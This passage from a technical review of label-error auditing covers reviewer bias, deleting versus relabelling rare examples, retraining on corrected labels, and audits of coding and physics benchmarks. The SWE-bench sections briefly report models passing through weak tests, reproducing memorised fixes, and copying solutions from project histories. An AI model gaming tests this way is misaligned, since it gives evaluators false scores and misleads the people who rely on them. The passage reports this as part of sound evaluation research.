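If the margin is above a threshold, the program searches the training examples that carry the predicted label for the one that most supports the model's prediction. The reviewer sees the two examples side by side and can relabel either or both. Suppose the model classifies a digit labelled "7" as a "1", and the program retrieves a training image labelled "1". If that image is a 1, the "7" label is probably wrong. If it is a mislabelled 7, the reviewer has found the error that led to the model's wrong prediction. Teso and colleagues show the pair from the start, but a tool could instead show it after the reviewer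 has recorded an unaided first verdict.

### Collecting independent verdicts

A second verdict adds evidence only if the reviewer has not seen the first one. Independent verdicts also show how reliable a single reviewer is. Gröger and colleagues measured agreement among their medical experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.97 for whether two pictures showed the same object, but only 0.55 for whether a label was wrong. Because the experts agreed so well on the first question, the lower figure is probably due to the difficulty of judging a diagnosis from a photograph rather than to carelessness, so one expert's verdict on a label is weak evidence.

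Volkov and colleagues checked consistency by giving several annotators the same images without telling them. Annotators who fell below the expected standard received feedback and revised their work.

Reviewers also need answers other than "right" and "wrong". SelfClean instructed its reviewers to report an error only if they thought the label was wrong, and not just because the case was ambiguous, so ambiguous images counted as correctly labelled. Volkov and colleagues offered a "Not sure" button, which let annotators list candidate classes for a later check, and a separate option for images without any ImageNet class. Because that second option removes the image from the test, annotators had to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt.

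Al-azzawi and colleagues used the category "valid but hard" for correct labels that a model cannot reproduce, such as those for handwritten lines with unusual symbols, heavy overlap between strokes or poor image quality. In the three datasets with enough flagged lines to measure, reviewers confirmed a fault in 68% to 90% of the 50 highest-scoring lines. The rest were valid but hard.

The share of valid lines grows further down the ranking. For West African manuscripts in Arabic script, the team reviewed test lines on which the model got more than 25% of the characters wrong. The reported rates imply that 57 of these 99 lines were faulty and 42 were valid. Another 29 faulty lines had error rates below the cut-off. Most of these were in the wrong script, typically isolated numerals that the model could read. Raising the cut-off to 80% would have left only two valid lines to review, but would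 have found just 22 of the 86 faulty lines. Al-azzawi and colleagues do not report who the reviewers were or how often they agreed, so it is hard to know how reliably they distinguished faulty lines from hard ones.

### Settling disagreements and recording reasons

Gröger and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, which removes occasional slips but keeps any mistake that most reviewers share. A lead reviewer can do better by finding out why the reviewers disagreed. If a reviewer overlooked a rule, the rule settles the case. If no rule covers the case, the criteria need a new one. If the example lacks the information needed to decide, the right verdict is "ambiguous", regardless of the vote.

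The lead can do this only if reviewers record their reasons. Written explanations, like those in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, give the most detail but take a lot of time. Choosing from a short list of categories is quicker, and counting how often reviewers choose each one can show where the faults came from. In Muharaf, a set of historical Arabic manuscripts, 998 of the 1,431 faulty training lines were in the wrong script and 42 had a wrong transcription. In a Pashto dataset, 220 of the 320 faulty training lines had a wrong transcription and 98 were rotated. A simple program could probably find most lines in the wrong script and many rotated ones, leaving the transcriptions for people who can read Pashto.

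### Revising the criteria

Volkov and colleagues repeatedly revised their annotation guidelines, although they had expected an earlier analysis of ImageNet's problems to let them write reliable ones in advance. Shared test images and questions in the annotators' group chat revealed cases that the rules did not cover, so the team changed class names, definitions and the rules on what to mark.

Each change left earlier images annotated under older rules, so the team began reviewing the finished images again with the final guidelines. This second pass was still under way when they published their results. Other maintainers could reduce this extra work by recording which version of the guidelines each verdict followed. A shared definition can also be wrong, which causes the same error in every image of the class. Agreement between annotators will not reveal the error, because they all follow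 the same definition.

In the second pass, annotators saw suggestions from language models that can interpret images. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and these models do better together than either does alone. Their main evidence is the earlier comparison with GPT-4o, which suggests that the annotators and the model each catch some of the other's errors. However, the annotators decided which answer was right after seeing the model's, so some of them may have deferred to it.

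### How reviewers go wrong

In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) tested 51 people, mostly in technical jobs, for several known biases. Participants worked on short tables of data about invented people, based on Canadian census data. For each task, the researchers measured the share of participants whose behavior was consistent with the bias, and tested whether that share was above a level they considered tolerable.

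| Bias | Behaviour counted | Participants | Tolerable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking unusual for wrong | Flagged at least one unusual but valid record | 31 of 51 (61%) | 10% |
| Reacting to format | Flagged at least one valid record with odd formatting | 29 of 51 (57%) | 10% |
| Anchoring on an expert | Moved towards the expert's flags, among those who changed a verdict | 31 of 46 (67%) | 50% |
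| Deferring to a program | Switched to the program's suggestion | 5 of 51 (10%) | 10% |
| Preferring not to act | Left a missing income blank | 34 of 51 (67%) | 50% |
| Matching on similarity | Took two similar records for the same person | 24 of 51 (47%) | 10% |

All except deferring to a program were significantly above the tolerable level.

The first bias matters most for reviewing hard examples, because a flagged batch contains more rare examples than the full dataset. The unusual records included one describing a woman working in construction. If reviewers reject such records, a review meant to clean the data will remove records of people who are already poorly represented in it. Participants who flagged these records were also more confident than participants overall.

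The figures for the first two biases are probably too high, because the researchers asked for entries that were "incorrect or suspicious", and a careful person may want to check a surprising record without believing that it is wrong. One of the oddly formatted records gave an income as 61000, while others had a dollar sign and a comma, and many people who clean data would want to fix that inconsistency. No comparison group saw the same records with normal formatting. A review form can avoid confusing formatting problems with wrong values by asking about each separately.

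The expert had a moderate effect. Of the 46 participants, 31 moved towards the expert's flags, compared with about 23 if they had been equally likely to move away from them. Following an expert can be sensible, but the second verdict is then no longer independent evidence.

The low rate of deference to a program is only mildly reassuring, because the program's suggestion that a 35-year-old teacher had only finished high school was easy to reject. A wrong suggestion about a flagged example will often be plausible. With so few participants, the true rate could also be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

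The last two tasks have debatable answers. The missing income belonged to a volunteer, so zero is plausible, but leaving the field blank is defensible if nobody knows the income. Reviewers who are equally cautious about labels could end up keeping doubtful ones. The similar records were for Li Wei, a human resources manager earning $72,000, and Wei Li, a "People Operations Lead" earning $71,000. AbdElazim and colleagues treat them as clearly different people, but their job titles mean much the same thing.

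More experienced participants were not clearly less biased. Senior participants showed larger biases on most measures, and people in data-focused jobs rejected fewer unusual records but followed the expert more. These comparisons involve small groups, so they are only weak evidence that seniority makes people more biased. They do suggest that choosing reviewers by job title can't replace hiding scores and other people's verdicts from them.

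### Visual cues and the risk of deference

Model uncertainty can help reviewers decide where to look. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 online workers to correct the boxes that a detector had drawn around objects in street scenes. Each worker reviewed 15 images. Half saw plain boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders coloured from blue, for low uncertainty about the box's position, to red, for high uncertainty. The researchers told this second group to pay particular attention to red boxes but still check every box.

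The researchers measured the quality of each box by its overlap with a reference box they had drawn themselves, as a share of the area the two boxes cover together. The detector's boxes scored 86.9%. Reviewers raised this to 88.3% without colours and 89.0% with them, gains of about 1.4 and 2.1 points. With colours, the average time per image also fell from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds, or 7.2%.

The evidence that the colours improved quality is stronger than the evidence that they increased speed. The difference in quality remained significant in a model that accounted for variation between workers (p = 0.030), but the difference in time did not (p = 0.086). On easy images, the colours made no significant difference to either. After the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, the gain in quality was significant only for medium and difficult images.

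The colours changed which boxes workers edited. Without them, workers edited uncertain boxes less often than certain ones and spent much of their effort on boxes that already fitted well. With colours, workers edited uncertain boxes more often than certain ones, and edited blue boxes less often than the group without colours did. Editing blue boxes less often saves effort if they are accurate, but Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that it becomes automation bias, meaning too much trust in a machine's output, if the detector is wrongly certain.

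The detector's uncertainty had been adjusted to match its actual errors, which is difficult when reviewers doubt the labels themselves. When labelling errors are consistent, as with the memos labelled "letter" in RVL-CDIP, colours based on a model's confidence would lead reviewers away from the errors.

The time saved is about half an hour per 1,000 images, too little to justify skipping the boxes marked as certain. The gain in quality is a better reason to use colours, at least for scattered errors and a well-tested model. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest regularly asking reviewers to check boxes marked as certain and tracking how often they correct them. Showing some of these boxes without colours would also reveal whether the blue borders cause reviewers to overlook errors. The experiment used online workers for about 20 minutes each, so it does not show how specialists would behave,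 or whether people would check less carefully after weeks of mostly reliable colours.

### What expertise cannot settle

An expert can't recover information that an example lacks. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of people with white cream on their skin. The festival in the background of one suggests body paint, and the beach in the other suggests sunscreen, but either photograph could show either substance.

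Medical experts rejected 32% of the randomly sampled labels in DDI, although people had already verified the dataset extensively and SelfClean's automatic mode estimated that fewer than 1% of its labels were wrong. One reason may be that a diagnosis can rest on a biopsy or the patient's history, which a reviewer with only a photograph cannot see. Someone should therefore find out what a label was based on before a reviewer overrules it.

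Reviewers who know the subject also need to know what the dataset is for. Al-azzawi and colleagues counted stamps and signatures as faults because they wanted lines of text, but noted that researchers studying archives or identifying writers might want to keep them. Reviewers' cultural background matters too. All of ImageNet's new annotators had a European background and had to look up unfamiliar classes such as the abaya, a robe worn by many Muslim women.

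### What a corrected label costs

These studies do not report a cost per corrected label, but the cost of finding an error is easy to estimate:

cost per confirmed error = judgements per example × cost per judgement ÷ precision

Gröger and colleagues paid online workers $0.03 per judgement, or roughly $9 an hour. The workers confirmed errors in 36% of the top-ranked ImageNet images. Assuming five judgements per image, each confirmed error would cost about $0.42. This low price is misleading, though, because the same workers found no errors among the random images. The medical experts received authorship instead of pay, so their work has no listed price.

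Expert time per error found is a more useful comparison. At the experts' pace and the error rates in the 2021 audit of test sets, a single reviewer needs just under three minutes to find an error among flagged ImageNet images and seven minutes among unflagged ones. Review takes far longer when annotators must also write explanations. Those in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues spent about 76 minutes per error, although in that time they also produced new labels and explanations for every sentence pair.

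How much flagging reduces the work of reviewing also depends on the dataset. In tests with planted faults, Gröger and colleagues estimated that their ranking reduced the number of items to inspect by a factor of 5 to 50, depending on the kind of fault and the method they compared it with. When medical experts looked for real label errors in two sets of skin photographs, the reduction was 4.5-fold for one set, and there was none for the other.

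## Relabelling, removing or keeping reviewed examples

Once experts have recorded their verdicts, the maintainer has to decide what to do with each training example. The right action depends on why the example is hard.

| Expert verdict | Usual action | When to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong and the right one is clear | Correct the label | Leave it if the old label rests on better evidence, such as a biopsy |
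| The label is wrong and nobody can tell which is right | Remove the example or reduce its weight | Set it aside if a specialist or the original records could settle it |
| Several labels are defensible | Store all of them, or the share of votes for each | Tighten the criteria if people disagree because a rule is missing |
| No available label applies | Remove the example | Add an "other" class if the model will meet such inputs in use |
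| The label is right and the example is rare | Keep it and collect more like it | Remove it if it falls outside the task |
| The label is right and the model fails on the whole slice | Keep the examples and collect more | Change the model if more data does not help |

A weight multiplies an example's contribution to the training error. A weight of 0.5 halves the example's influence, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as removing it. Reducing the weight of a doubtful example limits the damage if its label is wrong, but also reduces the influence of a useful example if the doubt was misplaced. Raising the weight of rare examples increases the influence of the same few pictures, but gives the model no new ones to learn from.

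Storing several labels for an example helps only if the training and scoring programs can use them. When Larson and Leach reviewed RVL-CDIP, they recorded every category that fitted a page. The benchmark accepts only one label per page, so they left pages with several labels out of the corrected version.

### Why a model may need its rare examples

Deleting every example with a high difficulty score would avoid the work of reviewing them, but it can reduce accuracy, even if the examples are only a few per cent of a large dataset. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason for this.

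Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. The subpopulations follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a considerable share of the data. Any dataset drawn from this distribution will contain many singletons, which are the only examples of their subpopulation in the dataset.

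If a model can't work out a singleton's label from the other examples, it can only get it right by memorising it. Feldman defines the memorisation of example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

mem(i) = P(a model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ for xᵢ) − P(a model trained without example i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ)

If models get an example right 95% of the time when they train on it and 5% of the time when they don't, its memorisation is 0.9.

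Memorising a singleton is more useful when its subpopulation is more common outside the dataset. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all cases will often appear once, and the model will have to classify more of its members later. Memorising that one example can improve predictions for them. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the model will almost never use what it memorised. A learner cannot tell these two cases apart from a single example, so it has to memorise both kinds to be accurate.

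Feldman calculated the cost of not doing so for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons. Each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error rate, about five times as much as if it came from the rarest subpopulation. A learner that guesses among ten equally common classes gets nine-tenths of the singletons wrong, which costs

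0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, on top of the 15% error rate of the best possible learner.

By the same argument, the learner should memorise a singleton's recorded label if that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though some such labels will be wrong. But when a mislabelled example comes from a common subpopulation, the learner can infer the right label from similar examples, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. Deleting a picture of an ordinary horse labelled "deer" therefore loses little information, since many other horses remain.

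Expert review helps because an expert can recognise an unusual aeroplane from experience, while Feldman's learner has only the dataset. Like the learner, scores can fail to distinguish mislabelled examples from useful rare ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that both kinds strongly influence the model's predictions for those same examples. Useful ones also help the model classify at least one test example, but a program can detect this only if the test set contains something similar.

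*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory's results apply to more typical datasets. Feldman also assumes that the learner can't predict well on a subpopulation before seeing an example of it, which is probably less true of a model already trained on a much larger collection. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can be more useful than Feldman's account implies, because a model may combine them to handle new cases.

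Some of the evidence Feldman cites comes from differentially private training, which prevents a model from memorising individual labels. In one study, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. It also typically adds noise, so the lost memorisation may explain only part of the drop. The deletion experiment by Maini and colleagues is more direct evidence that the examples a network learns last can be worth keeping.

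### What deletion does to small groups

Developers also delete training data to save computing time, a practice called data pruning or coreset selection. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied its effect on small groups in ten datasets. In one, Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model can do well on average by looking at the background, but it will then fail on the few birds in the other setting. Dharmasiri and colleagues therefore also measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately.

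Average precision measures how well a difficulty score ranks these unusual examples near the top. For a random ranking, it roughly equals their share of the data. Forgetting counts reached 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random ranking, but only 35.9% against 30.4% on another dataset. EL2N and a score based on the model's uncertainty were clearly better than chance on all five datasets compared. A maintainer who deletes the Waterbirds examples with the highest EL2N scores will therefore delete a disproportionate share of the birds on unusual backgrounds.

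One type of score uses features from an existing network to measure how far an image or text is from typical examples. These scores were close to chance on the three most realistic datasets. They are less likely to single out a small group, but the study did not test whether they find wrong labels.

Average accuracy can hide the harm that removing examples does to some groups. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. When they used different scores and rules to choose which 10% of the data to keep, models with similar average accuracy had very different worst-group accuracy. *RCAP* (2026) reports that recent pruning methods can also fail in datasets whose classes are the same size, because some classes, such as cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, are harder to learn.

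Keeping the hard examples does not solve the problem by itself. Some selections that favoured hard examples had a weaker link between class and background, but the models trained on them did not reliably perform better on the worst group.

These results support a practical warning about deleting examples more than they support Feldman's theory. The unusual birds are a small group rather than singletons, and models fail on them because the background is usually a useful clue. Pruning also removes far more data than a typical clean-up, so deleting a few per cent should do less damage.

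Deleting examples from the majority can even help a small group. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) discusses a dataset of coloured digits in which 99% of the images belong to a majority group where colour indicates the correct label. Developers can drop majority images until the groups are equal in size, or weight each image in inverse proportion to its group's size. Both methods require maintainers to know which group each example belongs to, and they often don't.

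The share of records deleted from a dataset can also understate the share of people removed. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) examines a common rule for recommendation data that drops users and items with fewer than five recorded interactions. On data from the review site Yelp, the rule removed 42% of the interactions and 86% of the users. On another dataset, it removed 25% of the users.

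### A rare participant who looked like noise

In *Designing Data*, Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023) compared automatic deletion with human review on their own data. They recorded how phones moved while 33 people typed, then trained a network to recognise how each person was holding the phone. Participants also reported details such as their gender, ethnicity, hand size and phone size.

The researchers gave each recording a familiarity score. They took the activity of the network's last layer before the output, compressed it to fewer dimensions and estimated how densely the training data filled each region of the resulting space. A recording counts as familiar if it falls in a dense region.

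Many of the least familiar recordings were badly distorted, perhaps because people had dropped their phones or switched hands. But the recordings of an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone were as unfamiliar to the network as extremely noisy ones. Her data was valid, but the dataset contained few people with that combination of traits.

Hopkins and colleagues then automatically deleted the least familiar 0.1% of the data. For comparison, they deleted the same number of recordings after a person had checked that each one was noisy. Automatic deletion removed important rare cases along with the noise, and later attempts to improve the model were less effective than they were after human review. The researchers do not report how much less effective.

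Hopkins and colleagues also removed entire groups, one at a time, then trained models on the same amount of data as before. Accuracy usually fell on the missing group, and for one typing position it was worse than random guessing.

They also tested adding data by replacing some of the most familiar recordings with new ones from people whose traits matched the least familiar cases. Accuracy improved markedly in groups where it had been low and fell somewhat in groups where it had been high, so overall accuracy did not always rise. Adding rare examples to a dataset of fixed size can therefore involve a trade-off. The study had only 33 participants, so a "group" may be one or two people, and the results could differ with other participants.

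### Deleting flagged examples without reading them

In *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, Sweeney (2021) tried automatic deletion on MNLI, a set of about 400,000 sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. She flagged examples using a data map, confident learning and a vote of ten classifiers. Each method flagged between 19,600 and 24,700 pairs (roughly 5% to 6% of the data).

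Sweeney relabelled 102 flagged pairs for each method without seeing the recorded labels. Her labels differed from the recorded ones for 88% of the data map's pairs, 55% of confident learning's and 9.8% of the vote's. The comparison favours the data map and confident learning because she sampled from their 500 most suspicious pairs, whereas the vote could not rank the 14,000 pairs on which all its classifiers agreed.

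She then deleted every example that each method had flagged, retrained the model and tested it on HANS, a challenge set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, such as a sentence in which doctors visit a lawyer paired with one in which the lawyer visits the doctors. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly predict "entailment" for this pair. Training pairs that contradict this shortcut are useful, but they resemble label errors when judged using a model that has learned it.

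| Training data | Accuracy on HANS pairs without entailment | Same, after deleting as many random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 60.8% | |
| Without pairs flagged by the data map | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| Without pairs flagged by confident learning | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| Without pairs flagged by the vote | 9.1% | 10.2% |

Deleting flagged pairs lowered accuracy sharply, but deleting random pairs lowered it almost as much. Removing a random 5% of such a large dataset should not lower accuracy by 50 points, so much of the drop probably comes from differences between training runs. The confident learning run seems to have failed. Its model labelled every HANS pair "entailment" and got only 35.4% right on MNLI's own development set, about what a model that always gives the same answer would get. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that deletion helps, and it does not establish that deleting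 flagged pairs is worse than deleting others. Sweeney recommends relabelling by hand, starting with the most suspicious examples.

### Retraining on corrected labels

The evidence for correction after human review is stronger. Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on the corrected RVL-CDIP training set. Their published counts imply that about 13,100 of the 320,000 training pages received a new label. They removed another 23,395 that fitted no category, fitted several or remained unclear.

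They tested the models on 1,002 pages from other sources, covering 12 of the 16 categories. Most of the pages came from recent documents that had never been on paper. For each category they calculated recall, the share of its pages that a model classified correctly, and then averaged it across categories. This average rose for every model, by 1.6 to 9.6 percentage points. The table shows five of the models, with accuracy on RVL-CDIP's own test pages in the first three columns of figures and mean recall on pages from other sources in the last two.

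| Model | Original training and test labels | Only test labels corrected | Both corrected | Other sources, original training labels | Other sources, corrected training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| DiT (page image) | 92.8% | 93.1% | 95.9% | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.7% | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 96.3% |
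| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 97.2% |

Almost all of LayoutLMv3's improvement on other sources came from handwritten pages. It recognised 16% to 31% of them, depending on the run, after training on the original labels, and 93% after training on the corrected labels.

Larson and Leach relabelled some pages and removed others in the same step, so the results do not show how much each action contributed. They also used their own criteria to choose and label the pages from other sources, which favours models trained on those criteria. But they included only clear examples of each category, so disputes about boundaries are unlikely to explain a gain of this size.

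Correcting the dataset did not enable the models to recognise documents outside the 16 categories, such as sheet music. In a separate comparison, all nine models assigned higher confidence to their predictions on such documents after retraining. A maintainer who needs a model to reject these documents could keep the removed pages as examples of an "other" class.

### Why training and test labels need correcting together

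If a maintainer corrects only the test labels, the models still repeat the errors they learned in training. LayoutLMv3's accuracy then falls slightly, from 94.8% to 94.6%, but retraining raises it to 97.5% on the same corrected pages. The 94.8% is not directly comparable with the other two figures because the corrected test set leaves out 3,553 pages that had no single clear label.

Correcting the training labels but not the test labels can make an improved model look worse. Larson and Leach did not test this, but it could happen with their data. The original LayoutLMv3 predicted the archive's wrong label for about 884 test pages that reviewers later moved to another category. If a retrained model classified all of these pages correctly, testing it against the original labels would count those correct answers as mistakes and lower its score by 2.2 percentage points.

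A fair comparison is to train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, then score both on the same corrected test pages. LayoutLMv3 scores 94.6% when trained on the original labels and 97.5% when trained on the corrected ones. Testing on data from another source also helps detect a model that has only learned patterns specific to one dataset.

### Publishing the corrections

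Maintainers should keep the original label next to the new one, because a later reviewer may disagree with the correction. Larson and Leach published one record for each of the 400,000 pages, with the original label, the verdict, any corrected label and the annotators' notes. Each record uses the identifier from the original dataset, so people who already have the data can apply the changes. They also published their criteria, so other researchers can see which corrections depend on a boundary they would draw differently.

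Corrections also need version numbers. Larson and Leach's later figures replace some from their earlier papers, and a reader who sees only "corrected RVL-CDIP" can't tell which labels a score is based on. Stating the version with every score avoids this.

Correcting a dataset's labels does not update the results already published on it. Of 34 papers with results on RVL-CDIP, only five had made their trained classifier available, and outside users had uploaded versions of three more. For the remaining 26, someone would have to train the model again to score it on the corrected labels. Larson and Leach suggest that researchers who can't release a model should at least publish its prediction for every test example, which is enough to recalculate its accuracy if the labels change.

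Some findings should stay private. The pages contain Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses, which Larson and Leach replaced with invented ones in the version they released. They also withheld the list of where the real details appear and deleted annotators' notes that mentioned them, because readers could have used either to find the details in the original dataset, which is still available for download.

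## Checking benchmarks through the items that models fail

Benchmarks for language models also have labels, which are reference answers or tests that an answer must pass. Maintainers often look for faults among the items that models fail, since faults may be concentrated there, as wrong labels were among the ImageNet images that every classifier failed. As models improve, faulty items make up a larger share of their failures, so the search finds more faults for the same effort. If 5% of a benchmark's items are impossible to pass, they cause an eighth of the failures of a model that scores 60%, but half of the failures of a model that scores 90%.

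### Two audits of coding tasks

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task gives the model a problem report from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it. The model changes the code without seeing the tests and passes only if every test succeeds. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

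By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers judged each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

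They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that were not in the problem report. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One report describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check two others that the developers fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

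These 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

Yet OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the report doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the fact that a later version of the software added this parameter, so the model had probably seen the project's release notes in training. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce fixes or task details from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

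OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter analysed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and stopped recommending the benchmark.

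This audit also covered tests that check too little and so pass incomplete solutions. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the two totals, which would be about 24.7% and 23.3% without these tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. The three reviews therefore give fairly similar figures for tasks that reject good solutions, but the number that accept bad ones is much less certain.

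Models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests accept, and others may involve copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

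### An audit of physics questions

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, suspected that low scores on physics benchmarks were due more to the benchmarks than to the models. For four of the six benchmarks they examined, physicists reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics, and one on the other two.

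The reviewers sorted the failures into three kinds. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the reference answer, a grader error is a correct answer that the grading program rejected, and a model error is a wrong answer to a sound question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Failed and reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
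| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

In the first three sets, which Ansari and colleagues class as drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 failures (97.4%) were benchmark or grader errors. On a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the answer no credit. For a PRISM-Physics question about how long an electron takes to reach a detector, the reference answer is 33 nanoseconds, but the question doesn't give any distance or timing.

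The model may also have been wrong in some of the 148 cases. Each case received only one label, and a benchmark error took precedence, so a wrong answer to a faulty question was labeled a benchmark error. The labels are also less certain than the totals suggest. Two reviewers judged 196 of the 250 questions in the table and disagreed on 56. In 22 of those disagreements, only one reviewer blamed the model, which is more than the 12 model errors in the final count. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. All reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI model, which may have influenced them.

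Ansari and colleagues then removed the questions with benchmark errors, replaced the graders with a single procedure based on a language model, and tested the models again. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench and from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics. The rise on PHYBench comes mostly from better grading, since accepted answers increased from about 27 per 100 questions to about 78 on the 87 that remained. The rise on HLE-Physics comes entirely from having fewer questions, since accepted answers fell from about 96 on 202 questions to about 91 on 116.

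The removal may still be fair, since Ansari and colleagues note that the model often answered the removed questions correctly and lost the point because the reference answer was wrong. But of the 116 questions left in HLE-Physics, 104 are there because GPT-5.6-Sol passed them at least once, and nobody checked those for faults. This could favor GPT-5.6-Sol over other models, because faulty questions stayed in if it passed them and were removed if it failed them, even when another model had passed. Before the audit, Anthropic's Fable 5 was practically level with GPT-5.6-Sol on HLE-Physics, at 47.0%. Afterwards Fable 5 was three points behind, at 75.7%, and the selection may explain some of that gap.

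The team's work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, avoids this problem because experts reviewed every question. They found faults in 30. GPT-5.6-Sol had solved 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts, so reviewing only the 14 it never solved would have missed at least 16 faulty questions. The experts repaired 29 of the faulty questions and removed the other. With the same grader before and after, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same questions. This is stronger evidence that a benchmark understated the model's ability than the HLE-Physics result, provided that the repairs did not make the questions easier.

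CritPt is a set of 70 research-level problems with unpublished reference answers. Experts reviewed 56 of them and derived the answers themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on these 56, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Nobody had repaired any questions yet, so faulty wording can't explain the difference. The grading or the reference answers probably explain much of it, though the 14 problems without an available expert may also be harder.

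Once a benchmark's faults are fixed, developers can learn more about the model from its remaining failures. On 45 questions across the six corrected sets, GPT-5.6-Sol gave an accepted answer in at most one of four attempts. In all four attempts at one of these questions, it correctly found three numbers (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

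### What a review of failures leaves out

A benchmark can reject a correct answer (a false failure) or accept a wrong one (a false pass). Reviewers who read only failures can't find false passes. To see how this affects a score, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and a model can solve 80% of the sound ones.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 640 |
| Rejects every answer | 100 | 0 |
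| Accepts every answer | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 |

The model scores 74%, which is too low. Reviewers who examine its 260 failures find the 100 tasks that reject every answer. Removing these tasks raises its score to 740/900, or 82.2%, which is too high. To get the correct score of 640/800, or 80%, the maintainers would also have to remove the other 100 faulty tasks, which the model passes.

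In general, if a model solves a share p of the sound tasks, a share r of all tasks rejects every answer and a share a accepts every answer, then

score after removing only the faulty failures = p + a(1 − p) / (1 − r)

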